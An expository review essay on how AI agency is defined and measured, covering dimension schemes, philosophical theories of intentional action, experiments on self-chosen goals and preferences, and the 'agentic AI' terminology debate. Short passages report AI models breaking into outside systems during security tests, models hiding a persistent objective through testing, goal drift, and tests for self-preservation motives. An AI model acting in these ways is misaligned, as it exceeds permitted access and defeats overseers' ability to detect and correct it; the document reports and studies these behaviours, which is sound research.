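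Bent applies the minimum inconsistently. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner qualifies even though it can't improve through experience. Yet Bent excludes static expert systems, older programs that answer from a fixed store of rules, partly because they don't learn.

Bent's grades are also qualitative, and two people could easily grade the same product differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026) try to fix this in *Defining AI Agents*, which collects metrics and benchmarks for each of the five dimensions. One metric for robots that navigate scores each successful trip as the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken, and each failed trip as zero. A robot that takes a 20-metre route when the shortest is 10 metres, then fails its second trip, averages 0.25. The Tool Dexterity Index adds a point for choosing the best tool, subtracts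 a point for misusing one and half a point for overlooking a better one, and divides the total by the number of chances to use a tool.

Other parts of the collection are less developed. Lassiter and Bent found no definition of the "mastery" on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality are based, and call for new benchmarks for memory and awareness of the environment's state.

A deeper problem with using such metrics to measure agenticness is that most of them measure how well a system performs. A robot that takes a detour performs worse than one that goes straight to the goal, but it doesn't seem to be any less of an agent. Boddy and Joseph (2025) similarly argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that agent benchmarks in general conflate agency with intelligence by scoring reasoning, tool selection and completed tasks.

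### Eight dimensions, and the ones that recur

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wanted a scheme to cover every AI system, including those with no agency. They drew characteristics from twelve overview papers and reduced them to a small set of dimensions with four levels each: non-agentic, basic, sophisticated, and a speculative top level for human-like general intelligence. They then used Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches and summarises sources, to test the draft on 43 AI systems and suggest changes. One suggestion was an eighth dimension, normative alignment, which covers how well a system follows ethical and social norms. Wissuchek and Zschech checked the tool's reasoning but acknowledge that they couldn't verify every citation.

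The table roughly matches the dimensions of the four schemes by meaning. Directness of impact appears twice because it covers both acting alone and affecting the world.

| What the dimension concerns | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Wissuchek and Zschech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human direction | Underspecification, directness of impact | Autonomy | Autonomy | Operation (from on demand to self-organising) |
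| Sensing and affecting an environment | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Environmental interaction | Perception, interactivity |
| Goals and planning | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour | Reasoning |
| Memory and context | – | – | Temporal coherence | Contextualisation |
| Learning | – | – | Learning and adaptation | Self-improvement |
| Breadth | – | Generality | – | Knowledge scope |
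| Following norms | – | – | – | Normative alignment |

Independence from humans, contact with an environment, and goals or planning appear in all four schemes. Memory and learning appear in two. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found that only Bent used the term "temporal coherence", although other writers discussed memory under different names. The agreement among the schemes is weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently, since Bent took the dimensions partly from Chan and colleagues and from a 2023 OpenAI paper with a similar list. None of the four schemes includes intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. The philosopher Leonard Dung includes it in his five-part "agency profile", according to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026).

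### Whether the dimensions are independent

Dimensions of agency can be distinct and still tend to rise together, as height and weight do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect this. They think better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and that memory lets a system pursue goals that take longer. Bent likewise expects that if a system handles its environment better, it will be able to do more on its own.

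This does little harm to the idea of a profile, because the dimensions sometimes vary independently. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less generality. A coding agent's two modes differ in autonomy but have the same tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) also distinguishes a system's autonomy, which its configuration determines, from the actions open to it, which its tools determine. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also depend on separating the dimensions, since they varied an AI system's autonomy across fictional scenarios while keeping its efficacy, goal complexity and generality fixed.

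A more serious problem is that the definitions overlap. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish at a given success rate, where complexity is roughly the number of steps. Autonomy measured this way can't vary independently of the ability to pursue complex goals, and a very capable agent that asks permission before every step could still get a high score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales have a milder form of this problem. Their levels of autonomy rise from one task to most tasks to all tasks, which sounds like generality, and their top level of goal complexity requires a system to generate its own goals, which many people would call autonomy. Lassiter and Bent's compendium lists the Tool Dexterity Index under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, so one skill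 counts twice.

Boddy and Joseph would leave capability out of the definition of agency. Their three dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence. A weak model that spends all night trying one hopeless repair after another would score low on goal complexity, but Boddy and Joseph would presumably rate it high on persistence, which might well matter more to someone worried about runaway systems.

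They propose to measure these properties with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. "Agency sliders" would turn each property up or down by changing that activity. They offer no experimental results for this hypothesis. It also faces the earlier objection that internal states can't reveal objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal, because a probe learns from examples that somebody has already labelled as persistent or not.

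### Whether one number is enough

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add the levels into a single score, and there are good reasons not to. The levels are ranks, so the step from A.1 to A.2 need not be as large as the step from A.4 to A.5. The order of the systems would also depend on the weights. With equal weights, the thermostat would get 6, AlphaGo 7, the chatbot 10, the coding agent 13 and the driverless car 14. If efficacy counted twice, the thermostat would get 9 and rank above AlphaGo, which would get 8.

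Wissuchek and Zschech do add, though they keep two totals. They group knowledge scope, reasoning, self-improvement and normative alignment as "cognitive agency", and the other four dimensions as "environmental agency". Each dimension contributes up to three points, and a total of six counts as high. They classified four products as these stood in February 2025:

| Product | Cognitive agency | Environmental agency | Type |
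|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 7 | 3 | Research agent |
| Copilot Agents (automates set office tasks) | 5 | 6 | Task agent |
| Copilot Chat (answers questions) | 4 | 2 | Simple agent |
| Operator (fills in forms and navigates websites) | 8 | 6 | Complex agent |

Copilot Agents and Operator have the same total environmental score for different reasons. Copilot Agents remembers earlier sessions but handles only text, while Operator also reads screenshots but keeps nothing between sessions. With one point less for memory, Copilot Agents would have been classified as a "simple agent", the same type as a chatbot that can't act.

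Including normative alignment in the score also means a system that ignored every rule in pursuit of its goal would rate as less agentic than an obedient one. That may suit a company choosing software, but it makes the total a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

One can rank systems without adding up their levels by calling one system more of an agent than another only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. On the levels above, the coding agent then outranks both the thermostat and the chatbot. It can't be ranked against the car, which is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. The question "which is more of an agent?" therefore sometimes has no answer until somebody specifies in what respect. Even a single scale may hide differences. Wilson and colleagues object that levels of autonomy treat autonomy as one spectrum when it has several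 dimensions.

### Using degrees where the answer must be yes or no

A law has to settle whether a duty applies to a product, and it can do this with a graded scheme by setting cut-offs. Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem when they chose products for their catalogue. They required a minimum on four properties at once:

- autonomy of at least A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale;
- the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions;
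- permission to change things on a computer, with a choice of tools;
- the ability to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

Claude Code passed the test, and it easily makes three calls when it repairs auth.ts. A thermostat and a plain chatbot would fail. A driverless car would probably fail too, because driving is a narrow function. Excluding driverless cars is reasonable in a catalogue of general-purpose software, but it would make the test useless in a law about road safety.

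Cut-offs also leave some systems hard to classify. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (2025) applied Chan and colleagues' four characteristics through a series of questions, and the last question let the compilers include systems that didn't strictly fit. Researchers can use that kind of discretion, but a company needs to know in advance whether a rule covers its product.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's suggestions point to a different use, in which each dimension triggers its own duties. A system at A.1 might need only periodic review, while one at A.4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Systems that act on the physical world would need impact assessments, and systems with complex goals would need stricter checks that they pursue what their users intend. High generality would be a reason for rules that apply across sectors. A law written this way would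 apply several yes-or-no tests and might never have to define "agent", but it would still depend on the scales being good enough. The thermostat and the coding agent are both at E.3, so a rule based on efficacy could separate them only by adding another dimension, for example by covering systems at E.3 or above that also reach GC.3.

Boddy and Joseph want stricter limits, with a maximum level of agency for each sector and an absolute ceiling for all systems, similar to emission standards. Such a ceiling requires a reliable measure of agency, which their sliders don't yet provide.

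Any cut-off must also be tied to a particular scale, because scales number their levels differently. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy as equivalent to level 2 on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines levels by the user's role. An agent's profile can also change after the product goes on sale, when its maker adds memory or a customer connects it to new tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour regular reassessment of each deployment, and leave open when a modified agent becomes a different agent.

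## The view that today's AI systems are not true agents

Graded scales place a coding agent well above a thermostat. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no position on such a scale makes a system an agent, because today's systems lack something the scales don't measure. Some think these systems lack beliefs, desires and intentions, while others think they lack goals of their own.

### Acting intentionally

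The standard philosophical account of agency comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's and Donald Davidson's work on action in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on this account, an agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him is an unintentional action of hers, because she did it by intentionally turning on the light. If a thermostat does nothing intentionally, then nothing it brings about is an action.

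Davidson's work also led to a causal theory of intentional action, in which the agent's mental states must cause the action and explain why it made sense to the agent. In the simplest version, these states are a desire and a belief. The woman wants to see the room and believes that the switch will light it. Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate kind of state, because they think desires and beliefs can't explain how people commit to long-term plans.

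The states must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to let go of a rope that holds another man. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands loosen, and the man falls. The climber's intention caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to define "the right way".

Claude Code's edit to auth.ts is an action in this sense only if one internal state represents passing tests as a goal, another represents a certain line of code as the fault, and the two together cause the edit. Most defenders of the theory insist that these states must really exist inside the agent, so it isn't enough that people find it convenient to talk about what the program "wants". There are reasons to doubt that language models have such states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) describes the objection that a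 model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, and so may only be producing text that statistically fits its input.

The standard theory doesn't require agents to choose their own goals. A translator acts intentionally even when a client picked the text. Some philosophers describe more demanding kinds of agency. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents because they have desires about their own desires, as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. For Michael Bratman, "full-blown agency" needs policies that settle which desires count as reasons and that support a person's identity over time. The recent case against calling AI systems agents draws more on ideas like these than on the standard theory.

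### Agentic and agentive systems

Xing, Deng and Hou argue for this view in *Critique of Agent Model* (June 2026) by distinguishing "agentic" from "agentive" systems. An agentic system is competent because of workflows that engineers built around it, while an agentive system's abilities arise from its own internal organisation. Only the second kind, they argue, has genuine agency. They compare systems on five dimensions: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In their view, a true agent must contain the structures for all five, whereas current products get much of this from a scaffold.

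They also propose a design for an agentive system, the Goal-Identity-Configurator architecture. The table compares its parts with those of a coding agent such as Claude Code.

| Dimension | Coding agent | Goal-Identity-Configurator |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user supplies the goal and the model works out the steps | The system breaks its goals into a hierarchy of subgoals |
| Identity | Written instructions give the model its role | The system has an identity that evolves |
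| Decision-making | The model requests a tool and sees what happens | The system simulates the results of possible actions in a separately trained model of the world |
| Self-regulation | People set the permissions and cap the passes through the loop | A learned "configurator" regulates the system |
| Learning | The model stays fixed after training | The system directs its own learning, from real and simulated experience |

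The configurator is the least familiar part. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) studies a component of the same name, which decides when and how deeply to plan. In principle, it could also decide when an agent should update its world model, revise its identity or reconsider how it has divided up its long-term goals. In a coding agent, a person makes some of these decisions by choosing a setting or writing a new prompt.

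In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes from the paper, the agent changes its own parameters, the numbers set by training, in response to what happens while it is in use. It also trains on imaginary sequences of events that it generates with its world model. A coding agent's model doesn't learn in either of these ways.

Other work supports parts of this critique. Western University's *We the Doomers* follows AI agents through several generations of technique and finds that their goals have always come from outside. Engineers used to express these goals as numerical rewards and can now write them in ordinary language. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that agents built on language models have an "identity crisis". *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) explains why this is a practical problem. A customer who starts a software-engineering agent expects it to remain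 one, but a lot of irrelevant text in its input can change its behaviour much more than it would change a human engineer's. By contrast, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a view of brains in which prediction evolved to help regulate behaviour, and the parts that predict aren't separate from those that control muscles and store memories.

If these critics are right, a better scaffold won't turn an agentic system into an agentive one. In a comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

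The distinction has two weak points. First, what counts as "inside the system" depends on the boundary an observer chooses, as Abel and colleagues argued. Claude Code's memory and limits are outside the model but inside the combined system of model and scaffold. Xing and colleagues could reply that it matters whether the system developed these structures itself or an engineer built them. The second weak point is that engineers would also build the Goal-Identity-Configurator, at least at first.

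The other concerns goals. Coding agents already break some goals into subgoals, but doing so doesn't give a system a top-level goal of its own. Perhaps that goal could come from training, but people would still have shaped it, much as evolution and upbringing shape human desires. List points out that if free will required control over everything that had formed one's personality and preferences, nobody would have it. The same seems true of agency. Critics who say AI systems aren't agents because their goals come from outside need to explain why human desires that come from outside still belong to the person.

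### Beliefs, preferences and a maze

Wilson and colleagues argued in April 2026 that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency. For example, a robot may find its own way to a destination that people chose, so calling it "autonomous" tells us little. They think the definition must restore the properties that AI researchers dropped from Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion of agency, such as beliefs and intentions.

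They propose three criteria, taken from Davidson. An agent's actions rest on its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), follow sensibly from its understanding of the world (rationality), and can be explained by an observer as effects of those states (explainability). A person meets all three when she turns on a light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen.

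Wilson and colleagues use active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to make the criteria precise. An active-inference program contains explicit probabilities for what it takes to be true, which serve as beliefs, and for what it prefers to observe, which serve as desires. It selects plans that should lead to preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. An observer can inspect these quantities and trace an action back to them.

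Wilson and colleagues' demonstration uses a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, with each arrangement equally likely. A cue at the bottom shows which arm has the cheese. The program can go left, right or to the cue, but it can't leave an arm once it enters, so the best plan is to visit the cue first. At each point, they calculate the program's empowerment, the measure of control over later observations that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggested. If the program has *n* actions that lead to entirely different observations, its empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

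- At the start, left and right both mean an even chance of cheese or shock, so the program has only two distinguishable options: log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- In an arm, every action leads to the same observation: log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Wilson and colleagues interpret these as intermediate, zero and high agency. The example shows how information gives a system more control, but it is less convincing as a measure of agency. The program has the same kind of beliefs and preferences throughout, and its score changes because it has moved or learned something. A thermostat with no beliefs would also have 1 bit of control over its observations if its switch reliably determined whether the next reading was warmer or colder. The result also depends on how a programmer describes the maze. In a standard software version, which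 includes position in each observation, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

The three criteria can be applied without this measure, and they might not exclude language models. A program written with labelled beliefs and preferences is easy to explain, but a lack of labels doesn't show that a system has no beliefs or preferences.

### Replies to the demanding view

List argues that many AI systems probably do have beliefs and desires. Physicists accept that gravity is real because it explains so much, and he thinks we should likewise take a system to be an agent if we need to mention its goals and beliefs to explain its behaviour well. Describing the system's algorithm doesn't rule this out, just as describing someone's neurons doesn't show that she had no reason to vote. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations could help a model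 predict text, so training may produce them even though it rewards only prediction. Whether a particular model has beliefs is then largely an empirical question.

He also gives a two-part test for whether a mental state controls an action. The action must not happen without the state, and with the state it must still happen in other, similar circumstances. Researchers can apply this test to Claude Code by checking whether the edit would disappear if the system no longer represented the software tests as failing, and whether the system would still make a suitable edit if the files had different names. A positive result would be evidence that Claude Code has the kind of agency the standard account describes, but it wouldn't satisfy Xing and colleagues, because the goal might still come from the user's prompt.

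Other philosophers think that agency doesn't require mental states. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed "minimal agency" in 2009. As Wissuchek and Zschech summarise it, a minimal agent is distinct from its environment, can initiate interactions with it, and acts according to goals or norms. Bacteria qualify, since even simple organisms act to keep themselves in existence. This view is compatible with the standard account if that account covers only intentional agency.

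However, the concept of minimal agency gives little support to the claim that AI systems are agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also require metabolic self-maintenance, meaning that an agent keeps its own body going, which no coding agent does. They concluded that artificial systems fell short of even this basic kind of agency. By their definition, a bacterium would be an agent and Claude Code would not, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from their abilities.

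Floridi and Sanders offered a more permissive account in 2004, in which an agent interacts with its environment, can work without direct outside control, and learns from past interactions. These conditions don't include goals, metabolism or mental states. Wissuchek and Zschech add goal-directedness to these conditions and judge AI systems by function alone, while accepting that people still set most of the goals.

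The dispute may not matter to someone who mainly cares about harm. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) attributes the added risk to agents changing the state of other systems, so that an error spreads into records and later decisions. Deleting a customer database does the same damage whether the goal behind it came from a user or from the AI system itself. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests while pursuing tasks that people had set.

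This reply refutes the inference that a system is safe because it isn't a true agent, but it doesn't show that a goal's origin is irrelevant to safety. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "true agency" for systems with a persistent internal objective that doesn't come from a prompt. A deceptive model with such an objective could keep it hidden throughout testing, even when testers changed the prompts and conditions, whereas an operator can remove a harmful goal that exists only in the prompt by editing the prompt.

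### Looking for goals that nobody assigned

This definition suggests what evidence could decide between the two sides. Researchers could vary the prompt, the scaffold and the task, and check whether the system keeps pursuing an objective that nobody assigned through all the changes, even when that makes it do its assigned work somewhat worse. They could also look for a system that revises a long-term goal without being told to. No experiment has yet done all of this, but several from 2025 and 2026 test parts of it.

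The simplest approach is to give a model no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop that restarted them after every reply. He let them keep a memory between cycles and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set up projects and worked through them. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, then devised a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and finally listed bugs in its own simulation code. In four runs the models experimented on their own thinking, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

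These runs show that a model can supply its own goal and stick to it for several cycles. But the prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it was in effect instructed to have some project. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design rather than self-awareness. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent generate its own tasks and got a more modest result. The agent could propose and solve tasks, but it tended to repeat them, was sensitive to the wording of the prompt and couldn't form a representation of itself.

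Models also select goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human participants. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. These results are evidence against using models as stand-ins for people, but a system with unusual or inflexible goals could still be an agent.

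Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of something like desire in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this one than for creative tasks like writing metaphors, even when the output was equally long for both kinds of task. More capable models had a stronger aversion to tedium and more consistent preferences overall. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain the aversion, since developers want models to do tedious work. They couldn't test this directly because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

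A stable preference may still have no influence on anything except the choice that reveals it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promises compared the results:

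| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging the model to do well, against one without | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

A result of 50% would mean no difference. The models could evidently write better when urged to, and they didn't ignore the promises, since harmful ones made their work worse. But promising a model the outcomes it ranked highest didn't lead it to do better work. On the standard theory, a desire should help cause whatever the agent believes will satisfy it, so these rankings look more like dispositions to answer a certain kind of question than like desires. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, in which case even a real desire would have had no effect.

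Research on "goal drift" tests persistence by checking whether an agent keeps a goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines drift as a tendency to depart from that goal when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests that many models infer their task from the text in front of them.

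A survival motive would be harder to attribute to the user. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes self-preservation the first of five criteria for genuine digital agency, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a way to detect it. The researchers find dilemmas in which a model keeps making the same choice, then change them so that this choice threatens the model's survival. If the model switches, its survival seems to affect the decision, although no one asked it to protect itself. Even then, the model might be imitating the many stories in which machines fear being switched off, so researchers would need to repeat the test under different prompts and roles.

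The evidence so far favours an intermediate position. Current models can invent projects and have preferences that their developers probably didn't intend, but these experiments haven't revealed an unassigned goal that guided a model's behaviour across different tasks. If a future experiment reveals one, critics who require only that a goal persists should change their minds. Those who require a goal with no origin in human training would have no reason to, because no observation of behaviour could satisfy them.

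### Consciousness and moral status

None of these tests shows whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experiences. List's test concerns what best explains a system's actions, and Xing and colleagues' five dimensions concern how a system is organised. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* separates agency from consciousness and intelligence, and gives bacteria and the Venus flytrap as examples of simple organisms whose behaviour follows internal objectives. Philosophers disagree about whether agency requires consciousness, as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes, but both sides of the dispute about AI agents can leave that question open.

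Agency is a separate question from moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. A patient who wakes up during surgery and can't move has moral status although she can't act on her surroundings. The questions are somewhat related, since some philosophers think that an AI system's preferences could give people a reason to care about its welfare. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models they tested have experiences or moral status.

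## Whether "agentic AI" means several agents working together

Some writers use "agentic AI" only for several agents that coordinate their work, while others use it for any AI system with agent-like features, including a lone coding agent. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD review found that the industry uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" interchangeably.

### The narrow and the broad usage

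The OECD favors distinguishing "agentic AI" from "AI agent". It generally uses "agentic AI" to mean a system of several coordinated agents that break down a task, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods. Such a system works with minimal human supervision, in more open-ended and less predictable environments than a single agent does.

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) drew much the same distinction nine months earlier in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. They class a smart thermostat that learns the occupants' schedule as an AI agent because it does one job in isolation. Agentic AI would be several specialised agents running the house together. One forecasts a heatwave, another cools the rooms in response, using solar power before electricity prices peak, and others handle security and backup power. The agents exchange messages and share memory to reach a common goal, such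 as comfort at low cost.

Sapkota and colleagues think engineers need the distinction because a team of agents can fail in ways a lone agent can't, for instance when one agent passes an error to the next. Engineers who confuse the two may also build a team for a job one agent could do.

The broad usage doesn't require a second agent. Will Carter of Google defined agentic AI at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 by complex reasoning and the ability to act on a user's behalf (Digital Watch, *WS #283 AI Agents*, 2025). Anthropic's "agentic systems" even include workflows, which Anthropic doesn't count as agents. Public bodies also disagree about whether agentic AI requires several agents. The table compares definitions from regulators and governments, as quoted in Darous and in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a critique of legal definitions of agentic AI.

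| Body | What "agentic AI" requires | Does one agent with tools qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Several coordinated agents | No |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Coordination of several agents | No |
| European Commission (2025 report) | Several agents, each with its own subtask | No |
| Spain's data protection authority | One or more agents | Yes |
| ICO (Britain) | A language model or similar model combined with other tools | Yes |
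| New Zealand's business ministry | A system that designs its own workflow and uses tools | Yes |

The Commission isn't consistent. In an FAQ that Darous quotes, it says only that people "sometimes" use the term for configurations of several agents.

A policy paper from June 2026, *Agentic AI: Deployment, Adoption and Impacts*, uses "agentic AI" in both senses within a few pages. It quotes four definitions and concludes that all of them include collaboration among several agents, although two of them don't mention it. Its own definition requires planning, memory and tools but not a second agent, and it associates coordination with "more advanced configurations". It also concedes that the boundary between AI agents and agentic AI is often blurred in practice.

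### One coding agent, two labels

When Claude Code repairs the tests in auth.ts, it uses one model in one loop, so under the OECD's definition it is an AI agent but not agentic AI. Sapkota and colleagues classify a similar system the same way, Claude's "Computer Use", which reads a computer's screen and controls its mouse and keyboard. Under the ICO's definition, however, Claude Code is agentic AI because it combines a language model with tools.

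*Mind the Gap* calls the Commission's definition "a categorical error", on the grounds that a loop and tools make a system agentic, however many models take part. That criticism is too strong, since the Commission can define a phrase as it likes. But reserving "agentic AI" for several agents working together has awkward consequences, the oddest being that a single agent, however capable, isn't "agentic".

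The narrow usage also ties the number of agents to long tasks and light supervision, which don't always go together. If an engineer divides the repair of auth.ts among a planner, an editor and a tester, all running on the same model, and the user still approves every edit, the system has several coordinated agents but no more autonomy than before. Under the narrow usage, a single agent that worked unattended for a week would still be only an "AI agent". The same difficulty appears in Sapkota and colleagues' own paper. One of their tables gives AI agents a "single-step" planning horizon, yet they describe Computer Use as repeating a cycle of deciding, acting and observing until it completes the task.

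Agents that interact without sharing a goal don't fit the narrow usage either. In a conversation about agentic AI published by AIhub (2025), a news site on AI research, Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech recalled two programs that set prices for rival booksellers on Amazon. One charged 10% more than its rival, and the other charged 99% of the first one's price, so both prices kept rising until a textbook was listed at $17 million, as Das remembered it. The two programs formed a multi-agent system in the ordinary sense, but they weren't agentic AI in the OECD's sense because nobody had designed them to work together.

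Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, proposes returning to the older terms, "agent" for one system and "multi-agent system" for several that interact. He traces the popularity of "agentic" to a 1986 book by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who applied it to people who act intentionally and control their own lives. There is a good case for Botti's proposal, because "multi-agent system" covers rivals as well as partners and implies nothing about how long the agents work or how closely people watch them.

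### The complaint from multi-agent research

Botti also complains that people who build agents from language models are ignoring decades of research. The field of multi-agent systems emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The field's founders imagined agents that each worked for a different user. Because those users might want incompatible things, the agents would need social skills such as negotiation. Researchers later studied auctions for scarce resources, languages in which agents could make requests, and ways for agents to form teams. Applications remained rare, though US airports used some of this work to allocate security patrols and other scarce resources.

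In the AIhub conversation, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University said a recent paper on language models had reinvented Contract Nets, a 1980 method for programs to hand tasks to one another under contract. She thought reading the older papers could have saved time.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. One of them, Michael Wooldridge, co-wrote the 1995 survey that set out the weak and strong notions of agency. They accept that agents built on language models are reactive and pro-active, two of the four properties in the weak notion, but doubt that these agents have social ability.

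The main reason La Malfa and colleagues give is that developers train a model to answer users, then prompt several copies of it to act as a team. Many of the resulting systems amount to a vote among separate answers, which requires no negotiation. La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

Timing is another problem. When one agent processes data that another produces at random intervals, new data may arrive before the first agent has finished, so the system needs a queue or a way to tell the sender to wait. Multi-agent researchers have studied such problems since the 1990s, but most systems of language models avoid them by making agents take turns or run separately in parallel. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting on their own schedules,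 while one list of the literature has more than 1,400 articles.

They also object to agents using ordinary language to communicate. "A car is coming" may be information or a warning, and the receiving agent has to guess which. Older agent languages such as KQML label each message by its purpose. In Camel, a 2023 system in which two models instructed each other in plain text, the models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges.

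The last complaint is about "emergent" behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only when agents interact. Papers on simulated towns and societies often report it, but La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 of them and found that only a few defined a clear way to measure it. The rest mostly described whatever seemed striking, so it is hard to tell whether the agents coordinated or acted alike by chance.

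These counts are good evidence that most systems lack features the older field considered basic, but weaker evidence that the systems would work better with them. The papers also date from before the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the mix-ups in Camel may be a poor guide to current models. But using a better model doesn't by itself add a queue or a labelled message format to a system.

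### How builders answer

La Malfa and colleagues also present the case against their own view, drawing largely on published guides and frameworks from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies treat an agent as a component with a specific job. An orchestrator, which can be a program or a model, coordinates the agents by assigning tasks and tracking progress. In Microsoft's AutoGen framework, one agent might plan a report, another gather information and a third write the text. The agents don't have to bargain with each other, so the builders see no need to train them to do so.

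Builders can also argue that most practical tasks don't involve open environments full of unfamiliar agents, and that better memory and fewer errors will make plain text workable. One method has already cut the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, by 28% to 73%. La Malfa and colleagues reply that this method relies on resource-intensive tuning that doesn't carry over to other tasks. On emergence, builders can point to biologists, who learned about flocks of birds and ant colonies largely by observing them.

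Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University gave a more mundane explanation of these systems in the AIhub conversation. When one model handles a whole job, its input fills with unrelated material and it starts to make mistakes, so engineers divide the job into several model calls and chain them together. In his view, the result is "not an agent, it's just a computer program", with no more autonomy than any other. This supports La Malfa and colleagues' complaint about the name, but it also helps the builders' case, because the parts don't need to negotiate if they are only modules of one program.

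Who owns the agents seems to matter most here. An orchestrator can direct a company's own agents toward one goal, but it can't direct a customer's shopping agent and a shop's sales agent, because the two work for people with opposed interests and neither side would accept the other's orchestrator. Researchers developed the older work on negotiation and trust for this situation. The OECD review seems to cover it too, since PPC Land reports that, under the review, agentic AI is expected to negotiate and follow social norms. Many products with several coordinated agents can do neither but would still meet the OECD's short definition.

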